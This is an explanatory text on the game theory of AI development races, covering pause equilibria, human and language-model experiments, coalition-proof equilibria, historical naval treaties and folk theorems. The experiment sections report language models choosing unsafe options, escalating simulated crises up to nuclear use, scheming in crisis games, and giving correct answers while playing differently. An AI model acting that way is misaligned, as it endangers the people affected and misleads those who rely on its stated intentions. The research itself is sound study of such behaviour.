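In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, firms can sustain a joint pause for safety research without an outside enforcer. In the equilibrium where they pause, a firm that falls behind always races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks the pause gains only a temporary lead. The leader eventually pauses at some distance above the safety threshold and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the rival catches up while both are still too far above the threshold, neither pauses and both keep racing, so the catch-up racing that deters firms from breaking a pause can also end it.

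## Checking race models against experiments with people and AI agents

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind always races until it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied whether people behave this way. They and other colleagues have since had language models play the same game. Researchers have also run different games among three or more language models.

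### A race between two companies

Two participants play companies developing a technology. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The companies also divide 4 points in proportion to their speeds, and a company that chooses Safe loses 1 point. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

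The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, and tied companies split them. Only a winner risks a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

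The table gives a company's expected points if both companies stick to one option throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a 10 percent maximum, a company earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does. With a 60 or 90 percent maximum, each company does best to match its rival, as in an assurance game. At 60 percent, it should choose Safe if it thinks its rival is more than 68 percent likely to do so, but at 90 percent a 3 percent likelihood is enough. We should therefore expect much more restraint at 90 percent than at 60.

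A company that always chooses Safe is easy to beat, though. Its rival can win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once, which carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. That choice raises the rival's expected payoff from 59 to 99. When Fernández Domingos and Han also allow strategies that copy the other company's last move, both companies choose Unsafe in equilibrium at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, they start with Safe and then copy each other, so this version also predicts a large difference between 60 and 90 percent.

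### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the 100-point prize was worth £2.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent, which showed no difference. They added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. In that version, 69 percent of participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The higher rate of Unsafe choices at 10 percent is no longer statistically significant once the analysis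 accounts for participants' backgrounds and for the influence paired players have on each other.

Attitudes to risk did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival played Safe would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival played Unsafe. But in the regression planned in advance, which allows each pair its own level of risk-taking, the estimated effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance. That regression may be too strict, since copying can itself raise a pair's level of risk-taking. People probably respond to a rival's recklessness, but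 it is uncertain how strongly.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by about a fifth. One reason may be that players who like Unsafe get ahead by choosing it, so a lead partly reflects their willingness to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the results on rivals and position come from exploratory analysis and do not establish causes.

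They also simulated a population in which people copy strategies that earn more. If people copy reliably, Unsafe choices almost vanish at the 90 percent maximum. In the version that best fits the experiment, a person comparing two strategies adopts the one that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, and people switch at random fairly often. This much noise improves the fit, but it also makes the fit weak evidence about whether people follow the incentives.

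### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the two-company race. The average rates of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
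| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same average as people, but its choices depend on different things, so a forecaster who checked only the average would wrongly take it for a good substitute. The models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in players' first five rounds, though 13 percent of the records fitted none of them. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the theory than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always at the 10 percent maximum and almost never at the 90 percent maximum.

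A sentence in the prompt could affect the AI agents' choices more than the payoffs did. Pham and colleagues varied how willing to take risks the company's executive was said to be, and the boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more Unsafe choices than the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, the rate of Unsafe choices differed by about five points between those who had picked the safest gamble and those who had picked the riskiest.

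It is also unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. This test shows that a model can produce plausible moves without following the race, but not whether the seven models did so.

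### From two players to three or more

Nobody has yet run the race experiment with more than two people at a time. Pham and colleagues extended it to groups of three, four and five language models, still dividing 4 points a round and a single prize. Restraint becomes harder to sustain in these larger races because a tie splits the prize more ways. Over nine rounds at the 60 percent maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

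| Companies | Each, if all choose Safe | One that always chooses Unsafe while the rest choose Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 49 |
| 3 | 36 | 46 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 | 18 | 44 |

Racing alone loses points when there are two companies but gains points when there are three or more. The language models' choices matched this only in part. At the 60 percent maximum risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 18, 30 and 21 percent of the time in races of three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 89 and 87 percent of the time. In separate two-company races, the rates were 15 percent for GPT-5-nano and 50 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano's jump between two and three companies fits the theory, but the two-company and larger races came from different trials with different prompts, and each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races. Pham and colleagues therefore do not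 attribute any of the differences to group size.

A cleaner comparison comes from Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Attacking alone is the best outcome, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each of four models played 20 games under each set of rules:

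| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

War is more common with three agents than with two partly because there is one more agent that might attack. GPT-5 Mini's two-agent games stayed peaceful a quarter of the time, as they would if each agent independently attacked half the time. Three such agents would all refrain from attacking an eighth of the time. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in about 71 percent of three-agent games, ten points below the observed rate, so the rest of the rise reflects a change in behaviour. The share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 percent in the two-agent games to 62 percent in the three-agent games. Much of the change comes from Anthropic's Sonnet model, which never started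 a war in the two-agent games but had wars in 30 percent of the three-agent ones.

The size of these effects may depend on how the models interpret the instructions. The prompt ranks the outcomes but does not specify whether agents receive the payoff for peace after every peaceful period or only once. If they receive it every time, an attacker gives up future gains. Sonnet reasoned this way, whereas GPT-5 focused on avoiding the worst outcome in the opening period. Of the 65 three-agent wars, 59 began in that period, before the agents had learned anything about one another.

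Larger simulations exist, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which eight language-model agents represented countries during a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. The researchers tested five models and found that all were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. Every simulation had eight countries, so the results don't show whether two or three would have escalated less.

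### When everyone shares the risk

In the race game, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a danger that all players share. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, then with probability *p* everyone loses what they have kept. If the other five each contribute their fair share of 20, the last player gains by doing the same only if *p* is at least one half, because contributing leaves it with 20 for certain and contributing nothing leaves it with 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1.

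In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent. Language models did not show this sensitivity. In 3,950 games with five models, four of the models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Several models could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

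Restraint that does not depend on the stakes can look reliable until the group changes. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. At a 90 percent risk, skipping the last payment saved Qwen 2 units but cut its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. Groups that had overpaid could absorb the shortfall. The game resembles the threshold game with every player pivotal, and a forecaster should ask whether an agreement would survive one small breach.

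Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that imitate higher earners. When the whole population is one group of six, the smallest contributors spread. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, the fair-share model spreads at moderate and high risk. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varied the size of the group that shares a dilemma. It found that groups of 64 ended in mostly selfish play in three games, while selection between groups of four partly restored cooperation in two of them. Enlarging the population may therefore have a different effect from enlarging the group that shares one dilemma. A hundred developers that interact in small clusters could behave quite differently from a hundred that all depend on one safety threshold.

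### What the games can show about companies and states

None of these games tests deterrence directly. A participant in the race game can answer an Unsafe choice only by choosing Unsafe too, which may not hurt the rival enough to deter it. Suppose one company always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the first. The first company stays half a step ahead and wins. Over nine rounds at the 10 percent maximum risk, it expects 107 points, against 59 if both had always chosen Safe. At maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, it expects only 47 and 12 points, so there the chance of a setback deters it. In Chupilkin's game nobody can retaliate, because the first attack ends the game. An experiment on deterrence would have to let players announce a penalty and then give up some of their own payoff to impose it.

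Because the risk is private, the race game can also make coming second unrealistically safe. At the maximum risk of 90 percent, the copying company in this example comes second and keeps about 17 points for certain, more than the winner's expected 12. A catastrophe that reached everyone would remove that advantage, but each company would then bear only part of the harm from its own haste, which might make it more reckless. The race experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

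People playing for a £2 prize, with none of their own money at risk, tell us little about how cautious a company would be if its survival were at stake. Their tendency to copy rivals is more likely to carry over to companies than the exact share of Unsafe choices, because copying also appears in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But boards, investors and regulators also influence a company's decisions, and none of these games includes them.

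Language models are worse stand-ins for leaders than their fluent reasoning suggests. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which pits models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, likens Claude's handling of escalation to sophisticated human behaviour and Gemini's scheming to that of real leaders. Such resemblances can come from training text about how leaders behave. In Chupilkin's ten-period game, Gemini's reasoning included the term "backward induction" and worked from the last period to the first. This is good evidence that the model has learned the theory, but not that a government would follow it. Chupilkin warns against reading his results as direct evidence about states.

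The models' behaviour is direct evidence only of how such models act when allowed to decide. A company that used them to negotiate or manage a shared resource would want to know that Qwen stops paying in the last round. Asking a model what it would do is not enough, since several of Huynh and colleagues' models gave the right answer and then played differently.

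## Whether groups would break an agreement together: strong and coalition-proof equilibria

In most race models and experiments, each player decides alone. Real companies and governments can talk before they act, and two of them may agree on a move that neither would make alone. A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a forecaster who relies on one also has to check whether a group would change strategies together.

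### Two tests for joint moves

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the *strong equilibrium* in 1959. As Aumann (1960) restates it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, a set of choices is a strong equilibrium if no group of players can all gain by changing their choices while everyone else's stay fixed. A group can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

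Few agreements pass this test. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain by switching from racing to holding back together, so mutual racing is not a strong equilibrium, and the game has no other candidate. Yet the switch would not last, since each player would then do better to race. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore proposed a test for players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. A joint move counts against an agreement only if the players who make it would stick to it. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, state the same idea recursively, which gives a procedure:

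1. Check each player alone. If anyone gains by changing, the agreement fails.
2. Check each pair. If a joint change benefits both, work out whether either would then gain by changing again. If so, ignore the joint change. If not, the agreement fails.
3. Check each group of three. Ignore a joint change if one member would abandon it, or if two members would abandon it together for something that both would keep.
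4. Continue in this way up to the group of all players.

An agreement that survives every step is *coalition-proof*. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

### The tests on the running examples

In the threshold game with three developers, the world can tolerate one racer, racing gains a developer 1, and disaster costs each developer 10. If all three race, each gets −9. A developer that stops alone gets −10, so nobody stops alone. If two stop together, they avert the disaster and get 0 each. Neither then wants to race again, because a second racer would bring the disaster back. Universal racing is therefore neither a strong nor a coalition-proof equilibrium.

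If only one developer races, it gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so it has no reason to join any group in changing strategy. While it races, the other two cannot get more than 0. The outcome with one racer is therefore a strong equilibrium.

In the linear game with three developers and *r* = 2, universal racing gives each developer 0. If two hold back together, each gets 1/3, but either could get 2/3 by racing instead. If all three hold back, each gets 1 but could get 4/3 by racing. Universal racing is therefore coalition-proof, because members of any group that agreed to hold back would gain by breaking the agreement. It isn't a strong equilibrium, because two or three developers would still gain by holding back together, even though their agreement would not last. Since universal racing is the only Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium.

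The table adds the other two versions of the linear game, in which only the payoff for racing differs, and leaves mixed strategies aside.

| Three developers | Nash equilibria | Coalition-proof | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold game | One races; all race | One races | One races |
| Linear game | All race | All race | None |
| Assurance version | Nobody races; all race | Nobody races | Nobody races |
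| Chicken version | Two race | Two race | None |

The two tests give different results when members of a group would betray one another. In the threshold game, each of the two developers that stop is pivotal, so fear of disaster keeps both in the agreement. In the linear game, nobody is ever pivotal, and a member of any group gains 1/3 by leaving it. *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system* (Greenberg, 1989) characterizes strong equilibria as the agreements that no group objects to, and coalition-proof equilibria as those to which no group has an objection that would itself stand.

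The assurance row is the most encouraging for a forecast. Universal racing is a Nash equilibrium in that game, but developers that can talk would stop racing together and not go back to it. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves nothing unless something else makes developers keep their promises.

Neither test accounts for how hard it is to assemble a group. With ten developers and room for one racer, universal racing fails both tests, but only because nine developers could stop together. A forecaster who doubts that nine developers could agree to stop at the same time should treat universal racing as a real possibility.

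### Threats that a group would not carry out

Joint moves also weaken some collective threats, such as the earlier one in which nine developers announce that they will all race if a tenth does. If the nine can talk after the tenth has raced, the threat is not credible, because they can agree to hold back and none of them would then want to race.

For games played in stages, Bernheim and colleagues define *perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium*, in which an agreement also has to survive joint deviations at every later stage. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies both concepts to problems that include established firms keeping a newcomer out of their market. Whether a collective threat is credible depends partly on whether the threateners would rather call it off together.

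Aumann proved that an outcome can be a strong equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if, for every group of players, those outside it can prevent its members from all doing better. Universal restraint in the three-developer linear game meets this condition. If two developers start racing, the third can race too, and the two then get at most 1/3 each, down from 1.

### Deciding together by lot

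Players who can talk can also coordinate by drawing lots. In the safer of the threshold game's two mixed equilibria, each of ten developers races with a small probability and gets about −0.05 on average. If they draw lots to choose the one that races, each gets 0.1 on average. The winner has no reason to stop, and the losers have no reason to race. The mixed equilibria therefore describe developers that cannot communicate, and forecasters should be wary of applying them to companies whose executives meet.

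Choices linked in this way are called *correlated*. Moreno and Wooders show that even non-binding announcements can produce them. Suppose two firms are considering entering a market with room for one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and the other gets −1, while both get −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. In the mixed equilibrium each enters half the time, so both enter 25 percent of the time. Suppose instead that each firm first announces "enter" with probability 3/4. If exactly one does, that firm enters and the other stays out. Otherwise each enters with probability one half. Both firms then enter only 16 percent of the time, and each firm's average payoff rises from −0.5 to −0.31.

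Correlation matters more with three players, because two can coordinate their choices against the third. In three-player matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. If all three choose at random and independently, players 1 and 2 win a quarter of the time. If players 1 and 2 secretly agree on heads or tails beforehand, they win half the time.

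No Nash equilibrium of this game is coalition-proof, because players 1 and 2 can always do better by deviating together. Moreno and Wooders therefore let players agree to correlate their choices. The game then has exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 always match each other and every player shows heads half the time.

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested this with real money. Players 1 and 2 each earned $7.50 if all three players matched, and player 3 earned $15 if they did not. Before choosing, the anonymous players could exchange typed messages for 15 minutes, either with the whole group or privately in pairs. In 69 games, players 1 and 2 matched each other 59 times and won 31 times, which is close to half the games and well above the quarter that independent choices would give.

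The ten failures to match came mostly from confusion. In four games, one partner proposed a change at the last minute, and in three, a player chose something other than what the pair had agreed. In further sessions where people played three times with different partners, Moreno and Wooders estimate that the error rate fell from 15 percent in the first game to 3 percent afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that people use private channels to act as a team. It doesn't show that they resist the temptation to betray a partner, because players 1 and 2 always won or lost together.

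### When no agreement is safe

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, even if players can correlate their choices. In an example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, the three players' payoffs never total more than 5, so the worst-off player gets at most 5/3. That player can always find a partner for a joint move that gives it 2 and the partner 3, the most anyone can get. Both would keep to the deal, but it leaves the third player with nothing, who can then make the same kind of offer to one of them.

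In such a game, a forecaster should expect partnerships to shift rather than predict any particular one. This problem doesn't arise in the running examples. The threshold game always has a strong equilibrium with exactly *k* racers. A general result from Moreno and Wooders covers the linear game. If repeatedly eliminating options that are worse whatever the others do leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof.

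### Who can talk to whom

Two players cannot plot against a third if everyone hears every message. Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014), in *Whom are you talking with?*, tested how much this matters with 210 people in Berlin. Three players each chose X or Y, which we can think of as keeping or breaking an agreement. Each earned €8 if all kept it and €4 if all broke it. If two broke it, they earned €16 each and the third earned nothing. If only one broke it, nobody earned anything.

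It is a Nash equilibrium for all three players to keep the agreement, since nobody gains by breaking it alone. But two players who break it together double their earnings, and neither would then go back to keeping it. Only the outcome in which all three break it is coalition-proof. People played eight rounds in changing groups, and at the end the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round.

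| Messages allowed before each round | Choices to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Public only | 65% |
| None | 22% |
| Private only | 21% |
| Public and private | 15% |

With public messages only, all three players kept the agreement in more than half of the groups, and in 63 percent of groups by the last rounds. In the other three conditions this almost never happened, and by the end more than 80 percent of groups had settled on breaking the agreement. When players could send both public and private messages, about 60 percent of them in the later rounds publicly promised to keep the agreement, repeated the promise privately to one partner and told the other that they would break it.

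In the published paper, *Communication structure and coalition-proofness*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2017) conclude that different communication structures lead to different coalition-proof equilibria. The data fit their conclusion, but this agreement was also at risk without private plotting. A player should keep it only if they think each of the others is more than 80 percent likely to do so, and groups that could not communicate at all also abandoned it. The private channel removed the reassurance that public messages had provided.

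AI developers would face this problem if two of them could win by pooling their computing power but neither could win alone. Such a pair needs secrecy, but two developers that want to stop racing in the threshold game do not, because the third also gains when they stop. We can therefore expect open talks to encourage restraint more reliably than private ones.

### Responses from outside the group

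In the procedure above, only members of the group that made a joint move may change their minds afterwards. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects that outsiders can respond too. In one of his examples, an agreement gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can move together to a result that gives 3, 3 and 0, and neither would then leave it, so the agreement is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would respond with a change that leads to payoffs of 1, 4 and 1. Player 1 can foresee that it will end up with 1 instead of 2, so it should refuse to join player 2.

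Xue also objects that the procedure ignores where a further change leads. In an example by Michael Chwe, the only coalition-proof equilibrium gives each player 2. Players 1 and 2 could get 3 each by moving together, but the procedure rules this out because player 1 would then change again. That second change would give both of them 4, so it is hardly a reason to rule out the first. The example is less clear than it looks, though, because player 2 could then change once more, getting 5 and leaving player 1 with nothing.

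Xue's own solution lets any group object to a proposal. Any other group, including outsiders, can then object to the result. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, and players join an objection only if they would prefer the final outcome it leads to. This makes no difference in the threshold game, because when two developers stop racing, the third gets its best possible payoff and has no reason to respond.

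### Paying the outsider to join

Zagare models an arms race among three states using the payoffs of the linear game with *r* = 2, and notes that each pair of states faces its own prisoner's dilemma within the larger one. When state A arms, B and C together get 2/3 if both hold back, 1/3 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They do best as a pair by holding back, but each could do better individually by arming while the other holds back.

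Schofield (1975), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action*, worked out when a group gains from restraint even though outsiders race. If *m* of the *n* players hold back, each gets *rm/n* − 1, which is more than 0 when

*m* > *n*/*r*

With three players and *r* = 2, two are enough. If *r* is below 1.5, only all three together gain. With ten developers the figures are:

| Benefit from one developer's restraint (*r*) | Smallest group that gains | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
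|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Outsiders always get 1 more than members, so every developer would like others to form the group. But Schofield shows that a group of the required size can pay the outsiders to join and still be better off, so the group should grow until it includes everyone.

Zagare illustrates this with three states. If two hold back and the third races, the two get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3, for a total of 2. If all three hold back, each gets 1, for a total of 3. The pair can therefore offer the third state 5/3 to hold back, which is a payment of 2/3 on top of its own share, and keep 2/3 each. All three are then 1/3 better off than if the third state raced. Any payment between 1/3 and 4/3 would leave everyone better off, and Zagare acknowledges that Schofield's model cannot predict which one the players would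 settle on.

Schofield's result, however, assumes that group members keep their promises. Under the coalition-proof test, the original pair would split up before it could make an offer. Promised payments increase the temptation to cheat, since a member that honours the deal gets 2/3, while one that races and refuses to pay gets 4/3. If the pair pays in advance, each of the three, including the one that was paid, still gains 1/3 by racing. A deposit of more than 1/3, which a developer would forfeit by racing, would remove the temptation. With ten developers and *r* = 2, the deposit would have to be more than 0.8, and somebody would have to hold it and detect the racing.

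Zagare suggests two ways a group might form without such an arrangement. A shared threat may push two states together for a while, as when some Western and Middle Eastern states drew closer after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Or a single player may get such a large share of the benefit that it gains from restraint even if no one else joins. If *r* is 2, that share must be more than half. Zagare also cites Russell Hardin's finding that universal restraint would nearly always win a majority vote against any other outcome, and takes it as an argument for an international body with the power to enforce what most states want.

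### Three naval conferences

Zagare compares Schofield's bargaining process with three attempts by the United States, Britain and Japan to limit their navies.

| Conference | Did the United States and Britain agree first? | Result for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921 | Yes, on a plan by the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes | Accepted limits after winning concessions |
| Geneva, 1927 | No, they could not agree on what equality meant | Stood by and profited from the dispute |
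| London, 1930 | Yes, after bilateral talks in 1929 | Accepted limits after winning concessions |

Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building the largest warships and a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. Japan wanted 10:10:7. It accepted the lower figure after the other two let it scrap the old battleship *Settsu* instead of the newer *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. These concessions resemble the payment in Schofield's model. The 1927 conference was meant to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it failed. The three powers reached a deal only after the Americans and the British found a formula for comparing large cruisers with small ones.

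The pattern fits the theory, but three conferences among the same three states are weak evidence for it. Japan may have accepted limits in 1921 for other reasons, such as the cost of competing with two richer navies. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was withdrawing, and the treaties expired two years later. Schofield's result explains how a group grows to include everyone, but not what keeps the last member from leaving once its interests change.

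Zagare concludes that treaties are most likely when *r* is large, either because the shared benefit is great or because restraint requires little sacrifice. He puts the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the first group. The treaties that keep weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed belong in the second. A ban on an AI technique that nobody yet wants to use would also require little sacrifice, so we would learn little from its success about whether developers would accept limits that required a large one.

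### Alliances that turn on their members

In the linear game, the worst a group can do to an outsider is to race, but real states can also combine to attack an outsider. Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei concluded in 2015 that, in their alliance-network model, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade.

Suppose there are three equal states, and any two allies can defeat the third and divide what it owns. If there are no alliances, two states gain by forming one and attacking. If all three are allied, any two can still attack the third, whose only allies are the attackers. Jackson and Nei's remedy is trade. If the victim owns 10, each attacker wins 5, so neither gains by attacking if each would lose more than 5 in trade with the victim.

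Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Balance of Power* (1989), because in their theory a threatened state can save itself by giving resources to one of the states threatening it. A group with more than half of all resources can eliminate the others. Suppose that A has 40 percent, B 35 and C 25, and that B and C threaten A. A can give B 15, leaving B with exactly half. B could then gain by attacking A with C's help only if it ended up with more than half, and C would refuse to help because B could then eliminate C as well. All three survive, although A has lost more than a third of its resources.

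This protection covers only states whose support could turn a losing group into a winning one. If three states have 30 percent each and two have 5, any two of the large states have a majority, and no group needs a small one to win. A small AI developer among three much larger ones could likewise have nothing to offer them in return for protection.

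## Whether future punishment can sustain restraint: folk theorems for three or more players

In the linear game, a developer gains by breaking a promise to hold back, and a promised payment only makes breaking it more tempting. This can change if the same developers choose again every round, because one that races now may lose the others' restraint later.

### Racing for good after one breach

Under the simplest punishment, *grim trigger*, everyone holds back until someone races, and then everyone races forever. Whether it deters a breach depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is lower for a developer that cares less about the future or doubts there will be a next round. If a developer values the next round's payoff at 95 percent of this round's and sees a 10 percent chance that the game will end first, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or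 about 0.86.

If all *n* developers hold back, each gets *r* − 1 a round, worth (*r* − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that races alone gets *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* once and 0 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1))

The table also covers a version in which each developer's restraint is worth 0.5 to every developer, however many there are, so *r* grows with the number of developers.

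| Developers | Required δ if *r* = 2 | Required δ if restraint is worth 0.5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, the required δ rises towards 0.5 as the group grows, because the gain from one round of racing rises from 1/3 towards 1 while the loss in each later round stays at 1. In the last column, a larger group has more to lose when cooperation collapses, so it needs less patience. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) notes that in standard models of competing firms, too, the required patience can rise or fall with the number of firms. A forecaster who assumes that more developers need more patience is also making an assumption about how the benefit of restraint is shared.

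The punishment doesn't have to last forever. With ten developers and *r* = 2, two rounds of universal racing deter a breach if δ is at least 0.53, and one round does if δ is at least 0.8. Both threats are credible in the subgame-perfect sense, because racing is each developer's best reply when the others race. For the same reason, universal racing from the start is an equilibrium at any δ.

### What the folk theorem promises

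Grim trigger punishes by returning to an equilibrium of the one-round game. Harsher punishments may exist, and their limit is a player's *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that knows their actions and responds as well as it can. In the linear game, the harshest thing the others can do is race, and the player then races too and gets 0. In the chicken version with three developers, the others can race and leave the player to choose between −1/3 for holding back and −1 for racing, so its minmax payoff is −1/3.

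Game theorists had long known that patient players can sustain almost any payoffs above their minmax payoffs. They called this the folk theorem because nobody could say who had found it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for subgame-perfect equilibrium with players who discount the future. With two players, any feasible payoffs that give each more than its minmax payoff can arise in equilibrium if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. With three or more, the theorem needs an extra condition.

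In the chicken version, if one developer races, the other two can respond by racing for good, leaving the cheater to hold back alone. The two then get 2/3 each and the cheater gets −1/3, and none of the three would gain by changing its own choice. This harsher punishment deters a breach if δ is at least 0.2, compared with 0.25 under grim trigger in the linear game.

Under the theorem, patient players can sustain many outcomes besides universal restraint. In the linear game with *r* = 2, one developer could race in every round while the other two hold back. The racer gets 4/3 a round and the others 1/3 each. Since 1/3 is more than the 0 they would get if everyone raced, the other two will keep holding back if δ is at least 0.5. A forecast of restraint therefore needs evidence that developers are patient and a reason to expect the equilibrium in which everyone holds back.

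### Three players who cannot punish one another

Fudenberg and Maskin show why the extra condition matters with a game in which three players each choose one of two options. Each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so each player's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, however patient they are. Without the extra condition, the folk theorem would wrongly imply that patient players can sustain an average of, say, 0.1.

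The proof has two steps:

1. Whatever the three players plan, one of them can get at least 1/4 this round. Each leans towards one option or the other, so at least two lean the same way, and each of those two chooses that option with probability at least one half. If the third player chooses it too, all three match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2.
2. Let *a* be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. The player found in step 1 can take 1/4 now and will get at least *a* on average afterwards, because nothing worse than *a* is an equilibrium. So *a* must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, which means that *a* is at least 1/4.

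Any punishment hurts the punishers as much as the player they punish. Player 2 must accept 0 to hold player 1 to 0. The group cannot later reward player 2 for this without giving player 1 the same reward, or threaten player 2 without threatening player 1 equally.

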